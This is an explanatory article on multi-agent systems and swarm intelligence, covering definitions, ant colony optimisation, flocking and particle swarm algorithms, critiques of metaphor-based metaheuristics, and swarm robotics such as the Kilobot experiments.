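# Multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence: how groups of AI agents differ from a single system

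## What counts as a multi-agent system, a swarm and a single system

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more agents that decide separately and affect one another's results. The agents can be programs, robots, animals or people. A swarm is a multi-agent system of many similar agents with no central controller. Swarm intelligence is the problem solving that arises from local interaction in a swarm, and also the name of the field that studies it in animals and software. In a single system, which older texts call a "monolithic system", one agent or program holds all the information and makes all the decisions. Researchers have worked on groups of artificial agents since around 1980, at first for jobs such as air-traffic control and vehicle tracking. In the past few years, developers have begun to build teams of language models, the programs behind chatbots. This has made two old questions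 more important: when a group does better than a single system with the same resources, and which failures can happen in a group but not in a single agent.

A warehouse in which fifty robots carry shelves to packing stations can be a single system or a multi-agent system, depending on how the robots are controlled. It is a single system if a planning program on a central computer tracks every robot and shelf, computes all fifty routes and sends each robot its motor commands. The same robots, filling the same orders on the same floor, form a multi-agent system if each one senses a few metres around it, exchanges signals with robots nearby, and chooses its own next job and route. This second design is also a swarm, because it has many similar robots and no controller.

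### Agents and how to count them

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Researchers have never agreed on a much stricter definition. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) acknowledged this in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* and defined an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. "Situated" means that the system takes in information through sensors and can change its environment. MYCIN, an early expert system, was not situated, because a user typed in the facts and MYCIN only gave advice. "Autonomous" means that the system acts without direct intervention from people or other agents and controls its own actions and internal state. "Flexible" means that it responds to changes in time, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents when that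 helps. Jennings and colleagues exclude the thermostat because it is not flexible, although it senses and acts unaided. The looser definition arguably includes the thermostat. It also includes ants, which matters more because much of the theory of how groups of agents behave began with insects.

The number of agents in a robotic warehouse depends on how much autonomy the robots have. Fifty robots that each choose their own route are fifty agents, but if they only carry out a planner's motor commands, they are all part of a single agent.

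The number of agents in a system depends partly on the level of description. Vehlken (2017), in *Swarm Robotics*, describes Genghis, a six-legged robot that Rodney Brooks developed at MIT in 1989. It ran on 57 finite-state machines, tiny programs that switch between a few fixed states. Most of them drove the legs, and none contained an instruction to walk forward. Walking resulted from local coordination between leg positions. Vehlken likens the legs to a swarm, while most people would see one robot. Durfee and Rosenschein, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, complained that authors were using "agent" for anything from a person down to a cluster of rules. For most purposes, it is sensible to count something as an agent if an engineer could take it out and run it alone, so a warehouse robot is an agent and a leg controller is a component.

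Genghis's walk is an example of emergence inside one body. In a group, emergent behaviour is a group-wide pattern that arises from the members' interaction, though nobody programmed it into any member. Suppose every warehouse robot follows the rule of swerving right when another robot approaches. In a busy aisle the traffic may sort itself into two opposing lanes, though no robot has a rule about lanes. The same robots may also lock up at a crossing, each waiting for the others to move. The jam is as emergent as the lanes, so emergent behaviour can be harmful as well as useful. It is also hard to design for. Jennings and colleagues observed that if overall behaviour "emerges", the link between the parts and the whole is hard to understand, and engineers fall back on trial and error. They were writing about single agents built from many simple behaviours, like Genghis, but they also listed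 chaotic or oscillating behaviour of the whole system among the unsolved problems for groups.

### Number, control and goals

The number of agents, who controls them and whether they share a goal are separate matters. People often conflate them, taking "multi-agent" to suggest "decentralised" and "swarm" to suggest "cooperative". In the warehouse, each can change without the others. Fifty self-directed robots owned by one firm have a common goal and no controller. If two rival firms share the floor with twenty-five self-directed robots each, there are still fifty agents and no controller, but the goals diverge. If each firm then installs a central planner for its own fleet, there are only two agents, which are still rivals and don't control each other.

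Control in a group can be more or less centralized, and it can shift between members. Jennings and colleagues describe an early study of air-traffic control in which each aircraft was an agent with its own flight plan. When some of the aircraft were heading for a conflict, they chose one among them, for instance the best informed, to act as a central planner and plan safe paths for them all until the conflict was over.

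Designing a system also differs from controlling it while it runs. One team of engineers may write the program for every robot in a swarm and then not control what any robot does. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, accepts a global radio channel for loading a common program onto all the robots, as long as the robots do not use it to coordinate.

Goals are the hardest of the three to pin down, because agents can share a goal at one level and conflict at another. Two players in a tournament both want it to take place, but each wants to win. Durfee and Rosenschein describe a similar case, in which agents represented the two sides of a labour dispute. Both sides wanted a contract but ranked the possible contracts very differently. Agents with a common goal can also get in one another's way, for example when an important task goes unclaimed because the agents suited to it are busy with work that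 others could have done. Durfee and Rosenschein therefore concluded that an observer cannot tell a cooperative system from a collection of self-interested agents by watching their behaviour alone. Telling them apart requires examining how the agents work internally or knowing how they were designed.

| System | How many agents | Who controls them | Do they share a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with one planner | One, with fifty bodies | The planner | Only one goal exists |
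| Ant colony | Many, and similar | No one | Largely, at the level of the colony |
| Robot swarm | Ten or more, and similar | No one while it runs; a designer beforehand | Yes, by design |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | From two upwards | The orchestrator, in part | Yes, if the sub-agents follow their instructions |
| Market of rival agents | Two or more | No one, though an operator may set the rules | No |

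An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. This arrangement is controlled much like a single system, but the sub-agents still choose their own steps and see information that the orchestrator does not, so there is more than one decision-maker. How much the orchestrator controls them depends on how closely it checks their results.

As an example of a market, Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a shopping agent that tracks goods across online venues and buys some of them for its owner. To do this well, it needs to know its owner's preferences and budget, and something about the agents that bid against it or represent the shops. The market is decentralised like a swarm, since no one directs the group. It is not a swarm, however, because the agents may be few and quite different from one another, and each pursues a result that costs someone else money.

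### Where the terms come from

Some of the confusion over these terms dates back to early research on distributed artificial intelligence, the study of how several intelligent programs can work on a problem together. The 22 people who met for the field's first workshop in June 1980 had widely differing views of what the topic was, according to *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980). Jennings and colleagues write that the participants agreed to leave out how to spread a computation over several processors and to focus on how intelligent problem solvers could coordinate.

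Two camps formed within the new field. Researchers in distributed problem solving began with a task and assumed that the agents, being programmed computers, would share information, keep promises and tell the truth. The other camp called its subject "multi-agent systems". It borrowed the assumption that each agent pursues its own benefit from economics and game theory, and asked under what conditions such agents would still behave well as a group. As Durfee and Rosenschein recount it, the term was originally mainly about the agents' goals.

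One later definition, reported by Jennings and colleagues, focuses on control: each agent has incomplete information or abilities, nothing controls the whole system, the data are decentralized, and the agents run asynchronously. An orchestrator with sub-agents fits that definition poorly. But Jennings and colleagues also note that the term had by then widened to cover any system of several components that are at least partly autonomous. This wider use is about the number of components, and an orchestrator with sub-agents easily meets it.

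In *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown define a multi-agent system as one whose agents have different information, diverging interests, or both. If all fifty warehouse robots had the same complete map, goal and decision procedure, they would not meet this definition. Each would compute the same overall plan, so the group would amount to one planner running in fifty places.

"Swarm intelligence" has a separate origin, in robotics. Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the phrase in 1989 for cellular robotic systems, in which simple robots carry out a collective task without a common clock. Martinoli, in *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity*, also credits Suzanne Hackwood and notes that the agents they studied were simulated. Şahin reports that Beni coined the term as a "buzz word". Researchers studying social insects adopted it, as did programmers who used insects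 as a model for optimisation, the search for the best solution among many. A 1999 book by Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz extended it to any algorithm or distributed problem-solving device inspired by insect colonies and other animal societies. By then the term had little to do with robotics, and roboticists began to use "swarm robotics" for work with physical machines. But the core meaning has stayed fairly stable. Mastej (2025), in *Swarm Intelligence*, still describes such systems as decentralised and without access to global knowledge.

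### Language-model agents and classical swarm members

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. On its own it only produces text. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a web search or a way to run code. The model receives a task and a description of the tools, then writes a request to use one of them. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next step. The loop continues until the model outputs that the task is finished or a preset limit is reached.

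At any moment, the agent can use only what its model learned in training and the text in its context window, the amount of text the model can handle at one time. Once a file it read earlier drops out of the window, the agent can no longer use the contents unless it took notes and rereads those notes.

Starting more agents is easy because each can run on a copy of the same model. Copies have the same training, so they have the same knowledge and tendencies. They differ in their instructions, in the text they have processed since they started, and in the randomness that developers usually leave in the choice of each token.

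Şahin's criteria for swarm robotics can be used to judge how closely such an agent fits the classical picture of a swarm member. He meant them to measure degree rather than give a yes-or-no answer. The robots should be autonomous and numerous, although he thought most people would accept groups of 10 to 20. They should belong to a few large groups of identical machines, be relatively incapable on their own, and sense and communicate only locally.

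The obvious difference between a member of a classical swarm and a language-model agent is capability. The classical member is simple and knows little beyond its immediate surroundings, and an engineer can often write its rules on a single page. A language-model agent has broad knowledge and can plan for the whole group, and nobody can write out the rules it uses to make choices. But Şahin defined incapability relative to the task and set no limit on the complexity of hardware or software. An agent facing a body of documents many times larger than its context window is incapable in his sense, however much it knows.

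Groups of AI agents differ more deeply from Şahin's swarms in locality. Şahin wanted short-range communication because coordination through a global channel tends to fail as the group grows. Unless a designer restricts them to a neighbourhood, agents on a computer network can all write to each other and read the same file, whatever the distance between them. Cost and the context window still limit how much each agent can read. If fifty agents each send a 200-token message to all the others, every agent has 9,800 tokens to read before it does any work, and the whole group reads 490,000.

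Roles and messages differ as well. Şahin places most robot soccer teams outside swarm robotics because someone assigns the players different roles before the match. Developers do much the same when they instruct one copy of a model to plan, another to write code and a third to review it. A swarm robot or an ant typically passes on a few simple signals, while agents that use language can send each other plans, arguments, mistaken claims and orders. They can also coordinate by stigmergy, as insects do, leaving traces in a shared environment such as a folder of files. The name "swarm" fits a large group of language-model agents when the agents are similar and no one directs them, though many people now use it for any large group. A team under an orchestrator is another kind of multi-agent system.

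### Why a fair comparison needs equal budgets

Adding agents usually adds resources, which help whether or not the agents interact. Suppose one agent solves a certain kind of problem 30 per cent of the time, and a perfect verifier, a program that scores proposed solutions, can always pick out a correct answer. If five copies work on the problem without any contact, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The group does much better than one agent with a single try, but no better than one agent that tries five times. The five copies are not a multi-agent system by definition, because they never affect one another.

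An equal-budget comparison removes this advantage by giving the group and the single agent the same amount of tokens, agent-hours or money. Messages count towards the group's total both when agents send them and when they read them. The single agent must also be able to use its full budget, for instance by reasoning for longer, making several attempts, or keeping notes when the work outgrows its context window. The choice of unit matters because ten agents working in parallel may finish in a tenth of the time but use just as many tokens as one agent. Someone who needs an answer within the hour may reasonably choose the group even if a single agent would do better with the same number of tokens.

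Fifty self-directed robots in the warehouse will carry more than one robot because there are more of them. To learn whether local decisions work better than central ones, an engineer would give both designs the same fifty robots and the same total spending on computers and radio links, and change only where the decisions are made.

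## Swarm intelligence: how simple local rules solve problems

An ant colony has no central planner like the warehouse's. In *The biological principles of swarm intelligence*, Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz (2007) write that an ant has about 20 elementary behaviours, and that no insect can assess the whole colony's state or direct the other workers. Yet a colony offered two routes to food usually settles on the shorter one. Biologists worked out how around 1990, and programmers soon used the explanation to develop a method for solving optimisation problems.

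### Stigmergy and the double bridge

Ants coordinate largely by stigmergy, through traces they leave in their surroundings. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites rebuild a damaged nest. The workers drop soil pellets containing pheromone, a chemical that attracts other termites. At first the pellets land at random. Once a heap reaches a critical size, its scent draws more workers, who add more pellets and strengthen the scent, and a pillar goes up. Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz (2000), in *Ant algorithms and stigmergy*, point out that if there are too few termites, the pheromone fades between visits and no pillar forms.

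In *Ant Colony Optimization*, Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006) distinguish stigmergy from other communication by two features. It is indirect and non-symbolic, because insects communicate only by altering their environment, and it is local, because an insect must visit the altered spot to get the information. Message boards for language-model agents loosen both conditions, because the posts are in words and agents can read them from anywhere.

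The standard demonstration is the double-bridge experiment. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source by a bridge that split into two branches of equal length. The ants laid pheromone as they walked and tended to follow it. At first they used both branches about equally. Then, by chance, a few more ants took one branch, and its slightly stronger trail attracted others. Eventually the colony settled on one branch for most of its traffic, even though neither was better. Over many repetitions, the ants settled on each branch about half the time.

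Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, studied how ants choose between branches of different lengths. Ants that happened to take the short branch both ways got home first, so the short branch had the stronger trail when the next ants set out. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000), in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*, describe 14 runs in which one branch was twice as long as the other. In most of them, the colony chose the short branch without any ant needing to compare the two. In another 18 runs, the experimenters offered only the long branch at first and added the short one 30 minutes later. The colony stayed on the long branch because its trail was already strong and this species' pheromone lasts too long for the ants to switch.

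Goss and his co-workers modelled the choice with a formula. If m₁ ants have used the first branch and m₂ the second, the next ant takes the first with probability

p₁ = (m₁ + k)^h / [(m₁ + k)^h + (m₂ + k)^h]

The constant k reflects how readily ants take an unmarked branch, and h reflects how sharply they favour the stronger trail. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for h fit the experiments well. If 100 ants have used one branch and 50 the other, the formula gives the next ant a 75 per cent chance of choosing the busier branch. If h were 1, the chance would be only 63 per cent.

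These values came from fitting the colony's behaviour, but individual ants behave differently. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants*, filmed ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the pheromone at each point from the number of ants that had passed. Across 600,000 tracking events, an ant's turning angle was proportional to the difference in pheromone between its left and right, divided by the total. This response is similar to h = 1, which earlier models had ruled out as too weak to make a colony settle on one branch. Those models left out the noise in the ants' walking. An ant approaching a fork takes many steps, each with a small bias towards the side with more pheromone. The bias adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while the random wobble grows only with the square root of that number, so the ant's preference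 is strong by the time it reaches the fork. In a simulated bridge with these rules, about 70 per cent of the ants ended up on one branch.

Von Thienen, Metzler and Witte (2015), in *Modeling shortest path selection of the ant Linepithema humile using psychophysical theory*, reran the shortest-path model with pheromone responses measured in real ants, and the model still accounted for the results. The mechanism may differ in other species. In the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that ants turning back partway contributed much more to the choice of the short path than trail-laying in both directions did. Several different individual rules can therefore produce the same colony-level choice, which makes it hard to infer what individual ants are doing from the colony's behavior alone.

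### Ant colony optimisation

Dorigo and two colleagues introduced the first ant-based optimisation algorithm, Ant System, in 1991. They tested it on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are already about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours. Ant colony optimisation, the family of methods that grew out of Ant System, works as follows:

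1. Put the same small amount of pheromone on every link between two cities.
2. Place a number of artificial ants in randomly chosen cities.
3. Let each ant build a complete tour. An ant in city i moves to an unvisited city j with probability

 p(i→j) = τᵢⱼ^α · ηᵢⱼ^β / Σ τᵢₗ^α · ηᵢₗ^β

 Here τ is the pheromone on a link and η its desirability, usually 1 divided by its length. The sum runs over all the cities l that the ant has not yet visited.
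4. Optionally, improve each tour by small changes, such as swapping two cities. Most of the best versions include this step, called local search.
5. Update the pheromone on every link:

 τᵢⱼ ← (1 − ρ) · τᵢⱼ + total deposit

A fraction ρ evaporates. Each ant then deposits Q/L on every link it used, where L is the length of its tour and Q is a constant.
6. Go back to step 2 until time runs out, and keep the best tour so far.

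The exponents α and β set how much pheromone and distance count. Take the simplest possible case, in which ants choose between two routes of length 1 and 2. Both start with 1 unit of pheromone, half of it evaporates each round, and each route receives a deposit equal to its share of the ants divided by its length. Let α = 1 and β = 0, so that the ants respond only to pheromone. On average, the first four rounds go like this:

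| Round | Pheromone, short route | Pheromone, long route | Share of ants on short route | Deposit, short route | Deposit, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

By the tenth round, 94 per cent of the ants take the short route. Evaporation speeds this up by removing the uninformative initial pheromone. Without evaporation, only 61 per cent would take the short route in round 4.

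Unlike real ants, artificial ants can also take distance into account directly, through β. A typical setting is β = 5, which in the example would send 97 per cent of the ants down the short route in the first round, before the pheromone carried any information. Pheromone still matters because the nearest city is often the wrong choice on a full tour, but a good part of the method's performance comes from the simple rule of favouring nearby cities.

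The table shows averages, which hide the role of luck in small groups. With two ants, there is a 1 in 9 chance that both take the long route in each of the first two rounds. The short route's share in round 3 is then 0.20, not 0.65. More ants make such accidents rarer, but each extra ant takes computing time. If the total number of tours is fixed, more ants per round means fewer rounds in which to learn from the results. Dorigo and colleagues report that using about as many ants as cities is a good compromise.

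### Flocking and particle swarms

Craig Reynolds, a computer-graphics researcher, published a model of flocking in 1987 that needed no leader and no script for the flock. Each simulated bird, or "boid", reacts only to the boids near it and follows three rules:

- Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Alignment: steer towards the neighbours' average heading.
- Cohesion: steer towards the neighbours' average position.

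The program turns each rule into a small push, adds the pushes and moves the boid accordingly. The boids would pile up without separation and gradually drift apart without cohesion. With all three rules, the group turns much like a flock of starlings. Reynolds wanted convincing animation, so the boids have no problem to solve beyond staying together.

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart adapted the idea of a flock to optimisation in 1995. In particle swarm optimisation, each particle is a candidate solution, represented as a point in space, and the swarm looks for the point with the best score. The method suits problems with continuous quantities, such as the dimensions of a machine part, while ant colony optimisation suits problems made of discrete choices. Each particle keeps a record of the best point it has found and also has access to the best point found by the group. At every step it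 updates its velocity v and then its position x:

v ← w·v + c₁·r₁·(own best − x) + c₂·r₂·(group best − x)

x ← x + v

The first term keeps the particle moving in its current direction. The second pulls it back towards its own best point, and the third towards the group's. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The factor w, which damps the old velocity, was added later; the 1995 version in effect had w = 1.

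Suppose a particle on a line is at 10 and moving at −1. The best point it has found is 8, and the group's best is 4. With w = 0.7, both constants at 1.5, and random draws of 0.4 and 0.6, the new velocity is −0.7 − 1.2 − 5.4 = −7.3. The particle lands at 2.7, past the group's best. Overshooting is useful because it makes the swarm search around a good point as well as gather on it. If 2.7 scores better than 4, it becomes the new group best and the other particles are drawn towards it.

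Particle swarms do not use stigmergy. The particles share their results directly and leave no traces in the space they search.

### What the three methods share

Garnier and colleagues list four ingredients of self-organisation in insects: positive feedback, negative feedback, random fluctuations that the feedback can amplify, and many interactions between individuals. These interactions rely on local information. The same ingredients appear in the three computer methods, though more clearly in some than in others.

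| | Ant colony optimisation | Flocking | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | Good links gain pheromone and attract more ants | Boids that line up bring others into line | A good point attracts particles, which search around it |
| Negative feedback | Evaporation | Separation | The pull reverses when a particle overshoots |
| Randomness | Ants pick each next city at random, with weighted odds | Only in the starting positions | Random strength of each pull |
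| Information | Pheromone and distance on the links from the current city | Nearby boids | The particle's own best point and the group's |

Positive feedback turns a small advantage into a group decision. Negative feedback keeps that decision from becoming permanent too early, or keeps a flock from collapsing to a point. Randomness introduces alternatives, and Garnier and colleagues give the example of lost foragers, which sometimes discover new food and recruit nestmates to it.

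Locality is the shared feature that these algorithms follow least strictly. In the most common form of particle swarm optimisation, every particle can use the best result found by the whole swarm, though in some versions it uses only the results of a few neighbours. Many ant algorithms also include what Dorigo and his co-authors call "daemon actions", centralised steps that no single ant could perform, such as finding the best tour of the round and giving it extra pheromone. These programs often run on one computer that stores the entire pheromone table. By the definitions in the previous section, such a program is arguably a single system that simulates a swarm. Its success is good evidence that the search method works, but not that decentralised control works better than central control.

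### Early lock-in and sensitivity to parameters

The main weakness of these methods is that positive feedback amplifies whatever comes first, including a poor solution, as happened with the colony that stayed on the long branch. Whether a swarm can recover depends heavily on its settings.

In the two-route example, suppose the long route starts with three times as much pheromone as the short one. With α = 1, the short route's expected share rises from 0.25 to 0.29, 0.34 and 0.41, and the ants eventually favour the short route. With α = 2, its share starts at 0.10 and falls to 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05, and the long route wins. The ants favour the stronger trail so sharply that the extra traffic on the long route outweighs its smaller deposit per ant. With α = 2 and these lengths, this happens when the long route has more than twice as much pheromone as the short one.

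Bonabeau and colleagues recommend faster evaporation as a remedy, and programmers set it well above biologically plausible rates. But evaporation alone would not fix the α = 2 example, because it shrinks both trails by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. It helps if something keeps unmarked routes attractive, as k does in the formula for real ants. When both trails have faded to well below k, the ants choose almost at random again and may then settle on the short route.

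One of the most successful variants, MAX–MIN Ant System, has a similar safeguard. It sets a lower limit on the pheromone of every link, so no link drops out of consideration, and an upper limit, so none dominates. Ant Colony System, another variant, removes a little pheromone from each link as an ant crosses it, which makes later ants in the same round more likely to try other tours. Researchers have proved that both variants eventually find an optimal solution, but Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle acknowledge that these proofs do not predict how long that takes.

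Particle swarms can also get stuck. If a particle comes to rest on the group's best point, and that is also its own best, every term in the velocity formula is zero and it stays there. Once the whole swarm has gathered at that point, the search ends, even if a much better point lies elsewhere. A low w makes this more likely because the particles lose speed quickly. With w = 1, nothing damps their swings, which can grow until the particles fly far outside the useful region.

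Ant algorithms do poorly on some problems however their parameters are set. Bonabeau and colleagues report that ant colony optimisation does worse than other heuristics on problems generated uniformly at random. The method reinforces pieces that many good solutions share. If many pieces are equally likely to belong to a good solution, the pheromone doesn't favour any of them. Real problems often have more structure, such as clusters of towns that any sensible tour would visit together.

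### New animals, old algorithms

Ant colony optimisation and particle swarms are metaheuristics, search methods that users can adapt to many problems with few changes. Their success led researchers to publish many more, named after grey wolves, cuckoos, salps, black widow spiders and coral reefs. *BMR and BWR* (2024) cites a review of about 540 metaheuristics of all kinds, then proposes two more, neither based on a metaphor.

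Kenneth Sörensen published a well-known critique of this trend in 2015. *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017) sums up the case against metaphor-based methods as "it is not science" and refers readers to Sörensen's critique for the full argument. The basic complaint is that an animal story can suggest a mechanism but cannot show that the mechanism is good. The way wolves hunt, for example, gives no reason to expect an equation loosely based on it to schedule a factory well. The story also makes duplication hard to spot. If one paper describes "nests" and "eggs" and another "parents" and "offspring", a reader may not notice that the two programs do nearly the same thing.

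Christian Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Thomas Stützle have checked several of these algorithms by stripping away the metaphor and comparing the underlying method with older ones. *Salp Swarm Optimization* (2021) summarises some of this work. The "intelligent water drops" algorithm, which supposedly imitates rivers, relied on an unconvincing account of how rivers erode soil, and the improvements to it used ideas that ant colony researchers had explored many years earlier. Cuckoo search uses the same concepts as an evolution strategy from 1981, in which a program keeps a set of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, and retains the best from the old and new ones together. *Metaheuristics "In the Large"* (2020) reports a similar argument about harmony search, whose metaphor is musical improvisation, and puts part of the blame on incentives, because it is easier to publish a method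 that beats its competitors on some test than to explain which part of it makes it effective.

According to *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (2024), two leading journals on evolutionary computation now strongly discourage metaphor-based submissions. Lones (2019) took a more conciliatory approach in *Mitigating Metaphors*, describing the most-cited nature-inspired algorithms of the previous twenty years in plain terms and explaining what they share with older ones.

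The defence of the established methods is that they proved useful, and even *A History of Metaheuristics* accepts that early metaphors helped researchers find new frameworks. Dorigo and Stützle, who helped create ant colony optimisation, are among the critics of its imitators. Their method can be described without ants, as a table of numbers that tracks which links appear in good tours, plus a rule for sampling new tours from the table. Bonabeau and colleagues come close to this description when they call pheromone a summary of search statistics. But the ants led researchers to a mechanism that worked, and later studies connected it to established techniques in statistics and machine learning. That record supports ant colony optimisation, but a wolf or cuckoo algorithm needs its own evidence.

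### Uses, and how they compare with conventional solvers

By 2000, a haulage operation in Italian-speaking Switzerland was routing petrol trucks with an ant algorithm, and Unilever was studying one for factory scheduling. Bonabeau and colleagues rated ant colony optimisation the best heuristic then available for the sequential ordering problem, in which some tasks must come before others, and for real-world cases of the quadratic assignment problem, which involves placing facilities with the most traffic between them close together. They also describe methods based on other insect behaviour. In one, each paint booth in a truck factory acts like an insect that specialises in one colour and switches only when demand for another becomes high enough, which minimises costly colour changes.

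Network routing is closer to a true multi-agent system, because the decisions are spread over many machines. In AntNet, small software agents travel across a communications network and adjust the routing tables at the switching stations. Each agent strengthens the entries for its route, by a lot after a fast trip and only a little after a congested one. The developers tested AntNet in a simulation of a US research network under heavy load, with a 120-second surge in traffic. It delivered as much data as the best competing algorithm, with much shorter average delays. Bonabeau and colleagues found these results promising but called for intensive tests on real networks.

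On the travelling salesman problem, the original Ant System did poorly when there were many cities. Improved versions with local search were competitive with other general-purpose methods, such as genetic algorithms, but this comparison leaves out specialised solvers. In 2006, a team led by William Cook used one such solver, Concorde, to prove that a tour of 85,900 points was the shortest possible. An ant algorithm can find a good tour, but it does not show how far that tour is from the best one.

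More recent benchmarks mostly compare metaheuristics with one another. The studies cited in *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* found that many metaphor-based algorithms perform very similarly, which fits the suspicion that many of them are the same algorithm. These results do not show how any of them would perform against an exact solver or a good specialised heuristic given the same computing time. If a mature solver exists for a problem, it is the sensible first choice. The case for swarm methods is stronger when no standard solver fits the problem or when conditions change while the program runs. When a road closes or a cable fails, for example, the pheromone on little-used links helps the ants quickly build up an alternative route.

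## Swarm robotics: what changes when the agents have bodies

Swarm robotics is the design of groups of physical robots that coordinate by local sensing and communication. Swarm intelligence is a way of solving problems, and it can run entirely as software on one computer. An artificial ant in an optimisation program can occupy the same link as a thousand others and never needs charging, but robots take up space and their batteries run down. They also have to measure their surroundings with imperfect sensors, avoid hitting one another, and carry on when some of them break. IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory where Marco Dorigo works, describes the field as "embodied swarm intelligence" in an overview from about 2014.

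Stigmergy is also harder for robots than for ants. Şahin points out that robots send long-range signals with light and sound, which do not persist, while a pheromone trail remains after the ant has gone. He suggests placing electronic markers in the environment or having some robots stop and act as markers for the rest.

### Which robot groups count as swarms

Şahin's criteria for a swarm are that the robots are autonomous, numerous and similar to one another, have limited individual ability, and sense only locally. *Swarm robotics* (Brambilla, Ferrante and colleagues, 2013) sets no minimum number of robots. It also requires that the robots can change their environment, cooperate on a task, and work without central control or global knowledge.

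A drone light show does well on some of these criteria but fails the most important ones. Several hundred nearly identical drones form a picture in the sky. In a typical show, a program on the ground computes every path in advance, and each drone follows its own path using satellite positioning and a shared clock. The drones do not respond to their neighbours, so if one drops out, it leaves a gap in the picture. The show is a single system with many bodies, like the warehouse with one planner. The drones would be a swarm if they received only the picture and decided among themselves which drone should fill each point, though the show might look the same to the audience.

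Şahin excludes networks of fixed sensors from swarm robotics because they cannot act physically, but he accepts modular robots whose units crawl over one another, provided that no central planner directs them. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) describes swarming in its subtitle as "a capability, not a category". That description suits mixed systems, such as drones that follow a central plan while their radio link works and switch to local rules when someone jams it.

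### From a wanted group behaviour to individual rules

The central design problem is that engineers want a particular behavior from the group but can only program the individual robots. They have three main ways to find rules that produce it.

The most common way to design a swarm is to write the rules by hand and adjust them by trial and error. Each robot typically has a few states, such as "wander" and "wait", and switches between them with set probabilities. To make robots gather, an engineer might have each one stop when it meets others and make it less likely to leave the more neighbours it has. Another version uses virtual forces, much like Reynolds's flocking rules, and works well for formations. IRIDIA concedes that designing a swarm by hand is "more of an art than a science". Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues call the usual practice "code-and-fix" in *Property-driven design for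 swarm robotics*, and object that it is slow and depends entirely on the designer's ingenuity.

A second approach is simulated evolution. The engineer gives every robot in a simulated swarm the same small neural network, which turns sensor readings into motor commands. The program scores the whole group and carries altered copies of the best networks into the next generation. Researchers have used this method to evolve robots that move heavy objects together. Setting up the process is hard, especially choosing how to score the group. If warehouse robots score a point for each shelf they move, evolution may favour robots that push one shelf back and forth. The resulting network may also be hard to understand, which makes it difficult to repair.

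The third approach starts from a mathematical model of the group and derives the individual rules from it. Suppose the warehouse needs 20 of its 50 robots at the loading dock. Each robot at the dock leaves with probability a per minute, and each robot elsewhere goes there with probability b. If x is the share of robots at the dock, then on average

dx/dt = b(1 − x) − a·x

The share stops changing when x = b/(a + b), so the engineer needs this to equal 0.4. Setting a = 0.06 and b = 0.04 works, because about 1.2 robots then leave the dock each minute and 1.2 arrive. The robots don't need to send any messages. If ten of them break down, the other 40 settle with about 16 at the dock. The actual number fluctuates by three or four, and the group takes about ten minutes to make up most of any shortfall. Higher probabilities would speed this up, but robots would spend more of their time travelling.

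The equation leaves out travel time and jams in the aisles. Models like this can guide a design, but engineers still have to test the design on robots.

### Kilobots and the gap between simulation and hardware

Engineers do much of their design work in simulation, where robots are cheap and trials are fast, but a design that works there can still fail on real machines. In 2014, when few robot groups had more than 100 members, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard tested a swarm algorithm on 1,024 real robots.

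Each Kilobot robot is about three centimetres wide and slides along on two vibrating motors. It communicates by bouncing infrared light off the table, with a range of about ten centimetres, and can estimate the distance to a neighbour but not the direction. Each one cost $20, according to *A Swarm of a Thousand Cooperative, Self-Organising Robots* (Yong, 2014). The designers also needed a way to charge and program all the robots together, because even pressing a power switch for four seconds on each of a thousand robots would have taken more than an hour.

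The robots start in a packed group and form a given shape as follows:

1. Every robot receives the same program and a picture of the shape. The experimenters place four seed robots beside the group to mark where the shape should begin.
2. A seed sends out the number 0. Robots that receive a 0 take the value 1, robots that receive a 1 but no 0 take the value 2, and so on. The value indicates roughly how far a robot is from the seed.
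3. By comparing values with its neighbours, a robot can tell whether it is on the outer edge. Robots on the edge set off at random moments, to avoid congestion, and follow the edge of the group to the seeds.
4. Robots that already know their position broadcast it. A moving robot measures its distance to at least three of them, not all in a line, and calculates its own position.
5. Once inside the shape, a robot keeps following the edge until it is about to leave the shape or comes up against a stopped robot with the same value as its own. It then stops for good.

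The stopped robots give later arrivals a reference for their own positions, which is the second of Şahin's substitutes for pheromone.

The full group formed a letter K and a star without human help, taking about 12 hours for each. The shapes were recognisable but slightly warped. An overhead camera showed that the robots' true positions differed from the ones they had calculated. Small errors had carried over from one robot to the next. When about 100 robots built the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time but the robots packed together differently.

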